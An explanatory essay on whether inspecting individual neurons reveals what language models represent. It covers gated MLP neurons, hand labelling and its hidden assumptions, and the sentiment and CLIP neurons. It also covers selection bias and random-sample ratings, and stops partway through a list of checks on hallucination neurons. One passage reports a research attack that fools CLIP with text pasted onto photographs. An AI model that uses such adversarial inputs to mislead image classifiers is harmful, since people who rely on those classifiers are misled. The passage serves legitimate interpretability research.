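# Can inspecting individual neurons show what a large language model represents?

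## Neurons, activations and how inspection works

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the network automatically, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One of their oldest methods is to choose a single unit of the network, called a neuron, collect the texts to which it responds most strongly, and look for what those texts have in common. If they all describe loud noises, the researcher labels the neuron "loud noises".

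In the early 2020s, much of the field lost faith in these labels, mainly because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reopened the question in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argued that researchers had misread the early evidence and that most neurons in current models make sense to a human reader. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with experiments from the same company, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and critics replied that month. Judging these arguments requires knowing what a neuron computes and what a person does when inspecting one.

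### What happens to a token

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information from a noun earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities for the next token.

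Both kinds of layer compute an update and add it to the vector they receive, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the updates from all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. A layer's update stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

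The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no more special than any other directions in it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Coordinate 812 of the rotated stream would be a mixture of all the old coordinates.

An MLP layer expands a vector from the residual stream into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result back to the original width. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Because the function treats each entry separately, mixing the entries beforehand would change the outcome, so the neurons form what is called a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, stress that this holds only for the values before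 the compressing step (the "down projection"). The layer's output is back in the residual stream and has no privileged basis. The architecture therefore gives a reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will be readable.

### The formula, with numbers

In older networks, a neuron has one set of input weights. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with incoming values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 0.666. A function called ReLU then changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's output is never negative. In this example, the output is 0.666.

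Most current open models use a gated neuron, which has two sets of input weights. Write x for the residual-stream vector at one token (after a rescaling step that can be ignored here). Then

activation = SiLU(gate weights · x) × (up weights · x)

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up", and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is a smoothed ReLU: close to z for large positive z, close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between that bottoms out at about −0.28. The neuron then adds

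activation × output vector

to the residual stream. Training fixes the output vector once and for all. The text can change only the single number in front of it.

Take a toy stream with three dimensions, and a neuron with gate weights (1, 1, 1), up weights (0.5, 1, −1) and output vector (0.1, 0, −0.2). On three different tokens it might do this:

| x | gate · x | SiLU of that | up · x | activation | added to the stream |
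|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 | (0.53, 0, −1.06) |
| (1, −1, 2) | 2 | 1.76 | −2.5 | −4.40 | (−0.44, 0, 0.88) |
| (−2, −1, 1) | −2 | −0.24 | −3 | 0.72 | (0.07, 0, −0.14) |

The top two rows have the same gate value, yet the neuron adds its output vector in one case and subtracts it in the other, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. In the bottom row, both inputs are negative, so the signs cancel and the activation is small and positive. None of the three activations is zero, and a gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero. When researchers say that a neuron "fires", they mean that its activation is far from zero, and they choose how far it must be.

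Many writers therefore describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call each sign a pole of the neuron, as in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Which pole is positive is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of all the up weights and of the whole output vector leaves a neuron's effect unchanged. A researcher who looks only at positive activations therefore ignores one pole for no principled reason.

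Negative activations are common in practice too. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool for browsing gated neurons. Their worked example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. The neuron's output vector points towards the token "again", and based on the weights, they expected mostly positive activations. But when they ran the model on text, 67.7% of the neuron's activations had a positive gate value and a negative up value, so the neuron was usually lowering the score of "again".

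### How many there are

According to Qwen's published configuration file, Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons in each, or 442,368 neurons in total. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that they are gated in the way just described. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, a website built by steering with each neuron in turn, gives the same total. Each neuron has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, so together the neurons account for about 5.4 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters.

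There are also far too many neurons for one person to label. Qwen3-8B is a small model by current standards, but with two poles per neuron it has 884,736 poles to label. At one minute each, that would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

### Inspecting a neuron by hand

The method comes from work on images. Feucht and Bau trace it to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed finding the input that maximises a neuron's response and looking at it. A computer can build such an image from scratch by adjusting pixels a little at a time. Text doesn't allow small adjustments, since there is nothing halfway between two words, so people who study language models mostly search existing text instead.

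1. Choose a text collection and run the model over it. Gerstner and Schütze used a random sample of the public training corpus Dolma: 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens, a little over 20 million tokens in all.
2. For each neuron, keep the passages with the highest activations and discard the rest. Storing everything is out of the question, because 20 million tokens through Qwen3-8B would produce nearly nine trillion activations. Gerstner and Schütze keep 16 passages per list and let each text appear only once, so that one repetitive document cannot fill the list.
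3. Read the top ten or twenty, with colour marking the tokens where the activation was strong. The words before the peak matter most, since the model processes text from left to right and nothing later can have influenced the neuron. The next token is worth a look as well, because the neuron may be helping to predict it.
4. Name the pattern, if there is one.
5. Record the name as the neuron's label.

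*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed so that few neurons are active at a time, and it gives typical examples of the labels this process produces. Its researchers examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They labeled one as planning verbs ("plan", "brainstorm", "discuss"), another as loud sounds, and another as the moral lesson at the end of a story.

The reading is less mechanical than the list suggests, as the "again" neuron shows. Gerstner and Schütze sorted its activations by the signs of the gate and up values and read the top passages for each of the four combinations. They found no pattern when both values were positive. The strongest activation was on "door" before "often", and the next was on the end of "volcanoes" before "body". With a positive gate and a negative up value, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The passages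 made obvious sense only when both values were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. In those passages the next word often was "again" or could well have been, as after "once". Someone who ranked this neuron's passages by raw activation, the standard procedure, would have seen "door" and "volcanoes" and probably dismissed the neuron.

Public websites now do the first two steps for anyone. Neuronpedia, the largest, gives each unit a page that shows its top-activating passages, the tokens whose scores it raises most, and how often it is active, with a box for trying out new text. In November 2026 the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation describes a different neuron, they cover fewer than one neuron in six.

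### Neuron, direction, feature, concept

Writers on this subject often slide between four words that mean different things. A neuron is a physical part of the network, one entry in the MLP layer's long list. A direction is any weighted combination of a layer's units, say 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero. There are as many neurons as the architecture provides and infinitely many directions. (Some papers, including those by Gerstner and Schütze, also speak of directions in the residual stream, where the idea is the same but the units are the stream's coordinates.)

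A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to track, whether or not a single neuron carries it. Some researchers use the word for the internal pattern that does the tracking. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* defines features as linear combinations of neuron activations, and reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 of them. A concept is the human idea that goes into the label, and it may not match a feature. Feucht and Bau relay an example from Wes Gurnee and coauthors, in which a small model has one feature for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A researcher looking for "capital letters" in the larger model would be looking for something it doesn't track as one thing.

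"Neuron" has also had other meanings. Older studies used it for the cells of recurrent networks, which carry a value forward from one token to the next, and for single coordinates of a transformer's hidden state (the residual stream). In work on images, it often means a filter, whose output is a map of values across the whole image. Results about one kind of neuron don't automatically apply to another. Hidden-state coordinates are the most likely to mislead, because they lack the nonlinearity, applied to each entry separately, that makes MLP neurons worth studying individually.

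### Six assumptions

A label describes one neuron. Inferring what the network represents from a collection of labels requires six further assumptions, which people who publish labels seldom state. Each assumption can fail on its own.

1. The neurons shown are typical. The GLUScope website deliberately displays only a few selected neurons, because nobody could look at them all. Twenty flawless labels from Qwen3-8B would be compatible with 442,348 neurons that no one can make sense of.

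2. The top examples stand for everything that drives the neuron. Sixteen texts out of 45,734 are 0.035% of the sample. A neuron may respond to one thing at its peak and to something else at the moderate levels where it spends far more of its time.

3. The examples share one concept. Cammarata recalls the most famous counterexample, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The field calls such neurons polysemantic. A reader can also err in the opposite direction, by stretching a vague phrase over passages that have little to do with one another.

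4. What fires a neuron tells what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when that neuron activates never mentions John.

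5. The neuron is the right unit. A neuron could respond to one thing and promote one thing and still be a fragment, if later layers respond only to the joint output of fifty neurons. Tigges and colleagues list this among the worst cases they set out to test, the possibility that the meaningful units are clusters of neurons or directions. Superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, would be one cause, and sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to recover such features, are the best-known response.

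6. The single accounts add up. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved have something recognisable to do with the fact. A complete and correct set of 442,368 labels would still leave out which contributions cancel, which ones the later layers use, and what attention carries from one token to another.

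## What reading neurons by hand has found

The best argument for inspecting neurons by hand is what people have found that way. Three findings did much to persuade researchers that single units were worth inspecting: cells in a small text model that tracked quotation marks and line length, a unit in a model of product reviews that tracked whether a review was favourable, and units in an image model that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Both text models were recurrent networks and the image model's units were filters, so none of these units was an MLP neuron in a transformer. The findings show that training can produce readable units, but they are only indirect evidence about a model like Qwen3-8B. In each case, only the part of the claim that someone also tested by other means has lasted.

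### Quotation marks and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict text one character at a time. Some learned from *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others from the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). The cells they read came from LSTMs, a recurrent design in which each unit, or cell, carries a stored number from one character to the next. At every character it computes

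new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

where both gates lie between 0 and 1. If the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate at 0, the stored number stays as it is. In principle, then, a cell could switch on at an opening quotation mark and stay on until the closing one, but as far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had shown this in a network trained on real text.

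"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" coloured each character of a passage by the value of one cell. Most cells had no pattern that a reader could name, but some had clear ones. One cell's value started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotations, inside code comments, or inside the brackets after "if", and another cell's value rose as code became more deeply indented.

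The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training sent error signals back over at most 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short patterns and then generalise to longer ones.

They also compared their networks with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from counts of what followed the previous 20. On *War and Peace*, their best recurrent network had a loss of 1.077 against 1.195 for the 20-gram model (lower is better), and on the Linux code 0.84 against 0.889. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting characters that depend on distant text, such as the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters. On closing braces in the code, it was only slightly better when the opening brace lay within 20 characters and much better at distances up to 60, after which its advantage slowly shrank.

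These comparisons show that the network kept track of line length and open brackets, but not that it used the cells in the coloured passages to do so, because Karpathy and colleagues never switched a cell off or changed its value. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) calls such results hard to interpret, but says they might hint at the roles of specific cells. Its own approach was to train small classifiers to read a hypothesised quantity from the network's whole state.

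Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Like the much smaller model that Karpathy and colleagues studied, it keeps a running character count, but no single unit holds that count. As the count grows, the model's internal state moves along a curve in a space of a few dimensions, and different features are active on different stretches of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model's internal state, and they also found character sequences that disrupt the count.

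### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron is the most useful case because other researchers re-examined it closely. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on over 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

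The researchers found the unit by fitting a logistic regression, not by browsing. They ran the network over labelled reviews and recorded the 4,096 cell values at the end of each one. The regression multiplies each value by a weight and turns the sum into a probability that the review is positive. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed unhelpful weights towards zero. When the researchers inspected what each unit contributed, one stood out. They then coloured reviews by its value and saw it rise and fall with the tone of the text as the network processed it.

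Radford and colleagues tested the unit by classifying IMDB film reviews according to whether its value was above or below a threshold. This was correct for 92.30% of the reviews. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, which is 0.58 percentage points higher. They took this to suggest that the unit carried almost all of the network's information about sentiment. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the public announcement, stated without hedging that the unit "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

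Accuracy shows only that the unit correlates with sentiment. To find out whether the network used it, Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. At +1, it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, "A waste of time and money." The −1 setting worked less well, and its reviews sometimes contained praise (one opens with "Great little item"). Radford and colleagues point out that the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, which might explain the difference. They printed random samples but didn't count how many had the intended tone, so the experiment shows that the unit influences the output but not how reliably.

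Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the claim that one unit held almost all the sentiment information. They trained classifiers on all the units in Radford and colleagues' network, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. They used sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short Rotten Tomatoes reviews (MR), customer reviews (CR) and full-length IMDB reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

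| Classifier's input | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on SST the classifier did slightly better without it, so the remaining units held nearly all the same information. Radford and colleagues had shown that the unit alone was almost sufficient for the task and inferred that the other units held little relevant information, but that doesn't follow when many units carry copies of the same signal. The choice of IMDB also made the unit look better than other datasets would have. On the three datasets of shorter texts, the unit alone scored about three points below the full set, and on SST it made nearly 40% more errors.

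Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times with new random draws. Most of the random sets beat the sentiment unit on SST, though the comparison is uneven because 100 units can hold more information than one. In a test that is harder to dismiss, they removed units in order of their weight in the full classifier, starting with the most heavily weighted. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit alone only when about 100 units were left.

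The deletions don't show whether the network could do without the sentiment unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input and left it running in the network. In an LSTM, each unit's output feeds into all the others at the next character, so the other units may have received some of their information about sentiment from the sentiment unit. Testing whether the network needs the unit would require holding it at zero while the network reads. The retest also did not address the generation experiment.

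Donnelly and Roegiest found a more practical weakness by adding one word to the end of every test sentence. With "Wonderful" at the end, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% on SST, and with "Terrible" it fell to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered accuracy there to 50.30%. When they averaged each unit's value over the whole text, accuracy on SST stayed near 89% whichever word they added. The problem therefore came from reading the units at the last character. Radford and colleagues had described their unit as an estimate of *local* sentiment, a qualification missing from the name "sentiment neuron".

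Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and again found one unit that strongly predicted sentiment, with the opposite sign, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that in a range of later models, a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Interventions along this direction change how the models behave, which is evidence that they use it. However, the direction need not line up with any one neuron.

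### Neurons for a person, in pictures and in writing

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. Two members of the team, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, found a neuron for Spider-Man while looking through the images that activated each neuron most. It responded to photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings, and a picture of the word "spider". The team compared it to a neuron that neuroscientists had reported in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. In a personal comment in the article by Feucht and Bau, Feucht is wary of the comparison, noting that CLIP has to connect pictures with words to do its job and that one of the neuroscientists has since come to doubt that line of work.

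The team tested some neurons far more thoroughly than reading top examples allows. For a neuron that seemed to respond to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images with activations ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and sorted them by hand into categories without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% had to do with Trump.

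The sorting also unexpectedly showed that images about black and gay rights had strongly negative activations, but there were only four of them. So the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights", took the top ten results for each before checking any activations, and ran them through the model. The new images reliably produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero.

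OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Neurons like this suggested that writing on a picture could fool the model about what the picture shows. The team tested this by pasting text onto 1,000 test photographs, covering 7% to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made the model's top answer "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "meow" made it "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and dollar signs made it "piggy bank" in 36.4%.

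All three of these texts came from reading neurons, but trying short names from the list of possible answers also produced working attacks, such as "shark", which succeeded 62.2% of the time. The success rates also don't establish that the dollar signs work through the finance neuron, since the same writing affects many other neurons. A check on CLIP's emotion neurons comes closer to a causal test. For each of several emotion words, the team took the neuron that contributed most, artificially raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for that word went up.

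### What the method is good at

Many other methods start from a list of concepts. Feucht and Bau describe one called Network Dissection, in which a separate model marks objects such as planes and heads in images, and researchers match each object to the neurons that are active in the same place. In probing, researchers choose a concept, such as German text, and train a small classifier to detect it from a model's activations. Researchers found the sentiment neuron in a similar way, using reviews that people had already labelled as positive or negative.

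Someone who reads a neuron's top examples needs no such list, so they can find things that nobody thought to look for. In CLIP, OpenAI found neurons that appear to count, neurons for styles of art, and one for signs of digital alteration. When Goh and colleagues generated an image to strongly activate a neuron for South Africa, it contained the text "Imbewu". None of them knew the word, and they learned that it was the name of a South African television drama.

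Some of the surprises matter for safety. OpenAI reports a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and another that linked the Middle East with terrorism. An auditor might have tested for the gorilla confusion, because photo-tagging software had made the same mistake before, but probably not for every such association. Goh and colleagues checked one of them by comparing CLIP's overall responses to pictures of words, rather than relying on a single neuron. Among words not containing "terror", the response to "Muslims" was the most similar to the response to "Terrorist".

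Reading is also quick, taking about a minute per neuron once the model has run over a text or image collection. Testing a label properly takes much more work. Cammarata, a member of the CLIP team, labelled more than 1,500 images to chart a handful of neurons.

However, failing to find a neuron for a concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was stored as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated structure. Searching for neurons that respond to particular topics can also miss neurons that have no topic, such as entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a prediction is.

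### Forming a hypothesis and confirming one

A reader who chooses a label to fit certain passages can't use the same passages to confirm it. Among thousands of neurons, some will appear to have a theme by chance. A test needs inputs that weren't used to choose the label and that could show it to be wrong. The twenty images from Google met that standard, unlike the four that prompted the search.

New inputs can test a label in two ways. One is to sample inputs at every level of activation and count how many fit the label, as with the 650 images for the Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues note that this reveals inputs that activate the neuron without fitting the label, but can overlook inputs that fit the label without activating the neuron. Most inputs leave a neuron close to zero, so a sample could easily miss a few pictures of Trump among them. The other way is to collect inputs that should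 fit the label and measure the neuron's response. The team also did this, using photographs of well-known people giving speeches. Photographs of Trump produced by far the strongest response, and those of politicians close to him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker ones.

Artificial inputs make such tests stricter. *LSTMVis* (2016) presents a tool for exploring recurrent networks, which its makers tried on an invented language of brackets nested up to four deep. They guessed that the network's hidden states mainly tracked the depth, and they knew the true depth at every position because they had written the language's rules. In *Curve detectors*, an article on an image model, Cammarata and colleagues chose their neurons partly because curves are easy to draw by computer, which let them generate whatever test images they needed.

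None of these tests shows that the rest of the network uses the neuron. Showing that requires an intervention, such as holding the sentiment unit fixed. Feucht and Bau give an example in which researchers instead set a unit to zero, in a network that classifies scenes. When the unit, labelled "snow", was set to zero, accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10 per cent. This is much stronger evidence for the label than any number of snowy pictures that activate the unit.

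Current work often pairs reading with another measurement. *Sparse Transformer* supports its hand reading of 20 neurons with an automatic test of 100. Its model scored 0.866 on the test and an ordinary dense model scored 0.565, while guessing would score 0.5. Some recent findings would be hard to make by reading alone. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition, both in sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that follow cycles of different lengths. A person reading their top examples might well notice numbers and dates, but would have little reason to think of addition.

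## Whether the neurons shown are typical

The units in the last section were all published because somebody picked them out. Two members of the CLIP team found the Spider-Man neuron while browsing, and a regression singled out the sentiment unit from 4,096 candidates. Careful tests can establish what such a unit does, but they reveal very little about the units nobody picked. If people tend to choose readable neurons, this selection bias will make a network look more readable in the published examples than it is.

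The neurons shown to an audience can be atypical even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose someone browsing neurons on a website finds the first thirty confusing and doesn't record them. The thirty-first responds only to chess notation, and a screenshot of it goes into a talk. The audience sees one readable neuron and isn't told about the thirty confusing ones. Karpathy was more open about this kind of selection than most. In a blog post on networks that predict text character by character, Karpathy said that the four cells shown were ones that had seemed interesting, and that many others were not interpretable.

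Neuroscientists have had the same problem with real neurons. Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in 2005 that recordings from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, gave a biased sample of its cells. A microelectrode picks up large cells more easily than small ones, and an experimenter lowering it through the tissue tends to stop at a cell that fires often and responds to the pictures on the screen. Cells that rarely fire, or that respond to none of the pictures the experimenter chose, are less likely to be reported. People who study language models can avoid this bias more easily, since software can record any neuron and draw neurons at random.

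### Galleries and random samples

A gallery of fifty vivid neurons, meaning neurons whose pattern a reader sees at once, shows only that the model has at least fifty of them. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, so the vivid share could be anywhere from about one in 9,000 to all of them. If it were 1%, there would be over 4,400 vivid neurons, enough to fill 88 such galleries without repeating any.

The gallery doesn't include a count of how many neurons its maker looked at, so readers can't tell how common vivid neurons are. If 1% of neurons are vivid, finding fifty means reading about 5,000 at random, which takes about 83 hours at one minute each. If half are vivid, about 100 neurons are enough and the work takes less than two hours, but the resulting gallery could look identical.

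A random sample includes that count by design. The table compares the gallery with several possible samples. The ranges are 95% intervals, which means about 95 in 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true share.

| What someone reports | Shares of readable neurons that fit |
|---|---|
| 50 chosen neurons, all readable | 0.01% to 100% |
| 20 random neurons, 10 readable | 30% to 70% |
| 100 random neurons, 90 readable | 83% to 94% |
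| 1,000 random neurons, 900 readable | 88% to 92% |
| 300 random neurons, none readable | 0% to 1% |

The last row is easy to check. If 1% of neurons were readable, each draw would miss them with probability 0.99, and all 300 draws would miss them with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If the share were higher, finding none would be even less likely. The size of the network hardly affects these figures, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 100 neurons would give the same range for a model with 50 million neurons as for Qwen3-8B.

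Random sampling is nearly useless, though, for finding a particular neuron. If exactly one of the model's 442,368 neurons responds to San Francisco, someone who reads 300 at random has a 0.07% chance of finding it. To have a 50% chance, they would have to read 221,184 neurons, which would take nearly two years of full-time work. Finding rare neurons requires a targeted search, which can't be used to estimate how common they are.

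The sample also has to cover the whole population of neurons. Random neurons from one layer are a fair sample of that layer only, and layers can differ a great deal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Softmax Linear Units* that they had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary transformers despite considerable effort. A sample from the middle layers alone would have missed this difficulty.

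### What random samples have found

Few researchers have asked people to rate neurons that had not been hand-picked. Elhage and colleagues did so to test a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), meant to make neurons easier to interpret. SoLU computes each neuron's output from the whole layer, so that large values suppress small ones. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

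The team drew 60 random neurons from each of five ordinary transformers, the largest with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They drew another 60 from each model's SoLU counterpart and 60 from one further variant, for a total of 660. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater usually saw about 20 passages containing strong activations and spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

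In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. With only 60 neurons per model, the true share behind the 33% could plausibly be from 23% to 46%, and chance could easily have produced the nine-point difference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. In that case, the test would underestimate the share of neurons that make sense on closer study.

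Keeping the raters blind prevented them from favouring their own invention, but they still applied different standards. One rater accepted only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. When the team discussed this afterwards, the strict rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. So the choice of rater could change the estimate by a factor of two, even with the same written instructions. The ranges in the table above don't include this variation because they cover only sampling error.

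Raters can also err in either direction. They may miss a simple pattern in the time allowed, or accept a theory that further passages would refute. They saw few passages that fitted a theory but left the neuron inactive, so a neuron that responds to only some music could pass as a music neuron. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that looks coherent when it is strongly active may not be coherent when it is weakly active.

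In 2023, researchers at Anthropic ran a harder test on the small model whose 512 neurons they had split into more than 4,000 features. One of them scored 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which, using passages from the whole range of activation. Each could score up to 14 points: 3 for the rater's confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The median learned feature scored 12, so strict scoring alone does not explain the neurons' low scores.

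A median score of zero is compatible with a finding that 35% of neurons are readable. If 65% of neurons are unreadable and score zero, the median is zero however clear the readable ones are. The two studies also used different models and showed different passages, so neither result can be used to correct the other.

Karpathy's blog post gives the oldest estimate, that about 5% of cells had learned interesting and interpretable algorithms. Karpathy gave no sample size or criterion and did not mention anyone else judging the cells, so the estimate is best read as an impression. The paper by Karpathy and colleagues shows selected cells but does not estimate the share. Their largest one-layer network had 512 cells, so 5% would be about 26, more than enough to fill a figure with striking examples.

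They did measure how often each gate in every unit was almost fully open or almost fully closed. Some forget gates were open nearly all the time, and none was consistently closed, so no cell ignored its past entirely. Selection bias can't affect this count because it includes every unit, but the count shows only that cells could store information for a long time, not what they stored.

All these models are old, and most are small. Even the 50-billion-parameter model dates from 2022, and none has gated MLP neurons like those in Qwen3-8B. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about current models. A 2026 estimate puts the share in current models near 90%, but comparing the old and new figures fairly would require running the same test on both generations, preferably with the same raters.

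### Choosing neurons with a classifier

Some researchers use a formula to pick the neurons. This removes personal taste from the choice, but the formula still selects for certain kinds of neurons.

A common method, also used to find the sentiment unit, is to train a classifier on all the units at once with a penalty on the size of the weights. The researcher then names the few neurons with non-zero weights after what the classifier detects. The usual penalty, called L1, is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation and the classifier needs a combined weight of 2. The penalty is |2| + |0| = 2 if A gets all the weight and |1| + |1| = 2 if they split it. Because the penalty is the same either way, when two neurons are only nearly identical, small chance differences in the data can decide which one keeps a non-zero weight. An L2 penalty, the sum of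 the squared weights, would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it favours splitting the weight.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much it matters in practice whether the neurons shown are typical. Gao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a tiny set of neurons both detects and influences hallucination, when a model makes up an answer. Cavus and colleagues adapted the procedure for two related Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 MLP neurons.

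The researchers used three sets of 2,000 questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions people had asked on the web). The model answered each question ten times. They kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the neurons' contributions to their layers. For Gemma, the classifier's L1 penalty left nine neurons on TriviaQA, eight on BioASQ and four on NQ-Open.

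Those few neurons detected hallucination well on two of the datasets. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemma's neurons scored 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues then ran five checks to test whether these neurons were special. For the first three, they used a repeat run on TriviaQA that had selected ten neurons, which brought the total to 22.

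1. Correlation: they looked for unchosen neurons that behaved like the chosen ones. Of the 22 chosen neurons, 19 had at least one close match, with a correlation above 0.7.
2. Stability: they repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training data. The average overlap, meaning the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either, was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.47 means about six in common.
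3. Penalty: they refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty and took as many of its top neurons as L1 had selected. These included one of the ten TriviaQA neurons, two of the eight BioASQ neurons and none of the four NQ-Open neurons.
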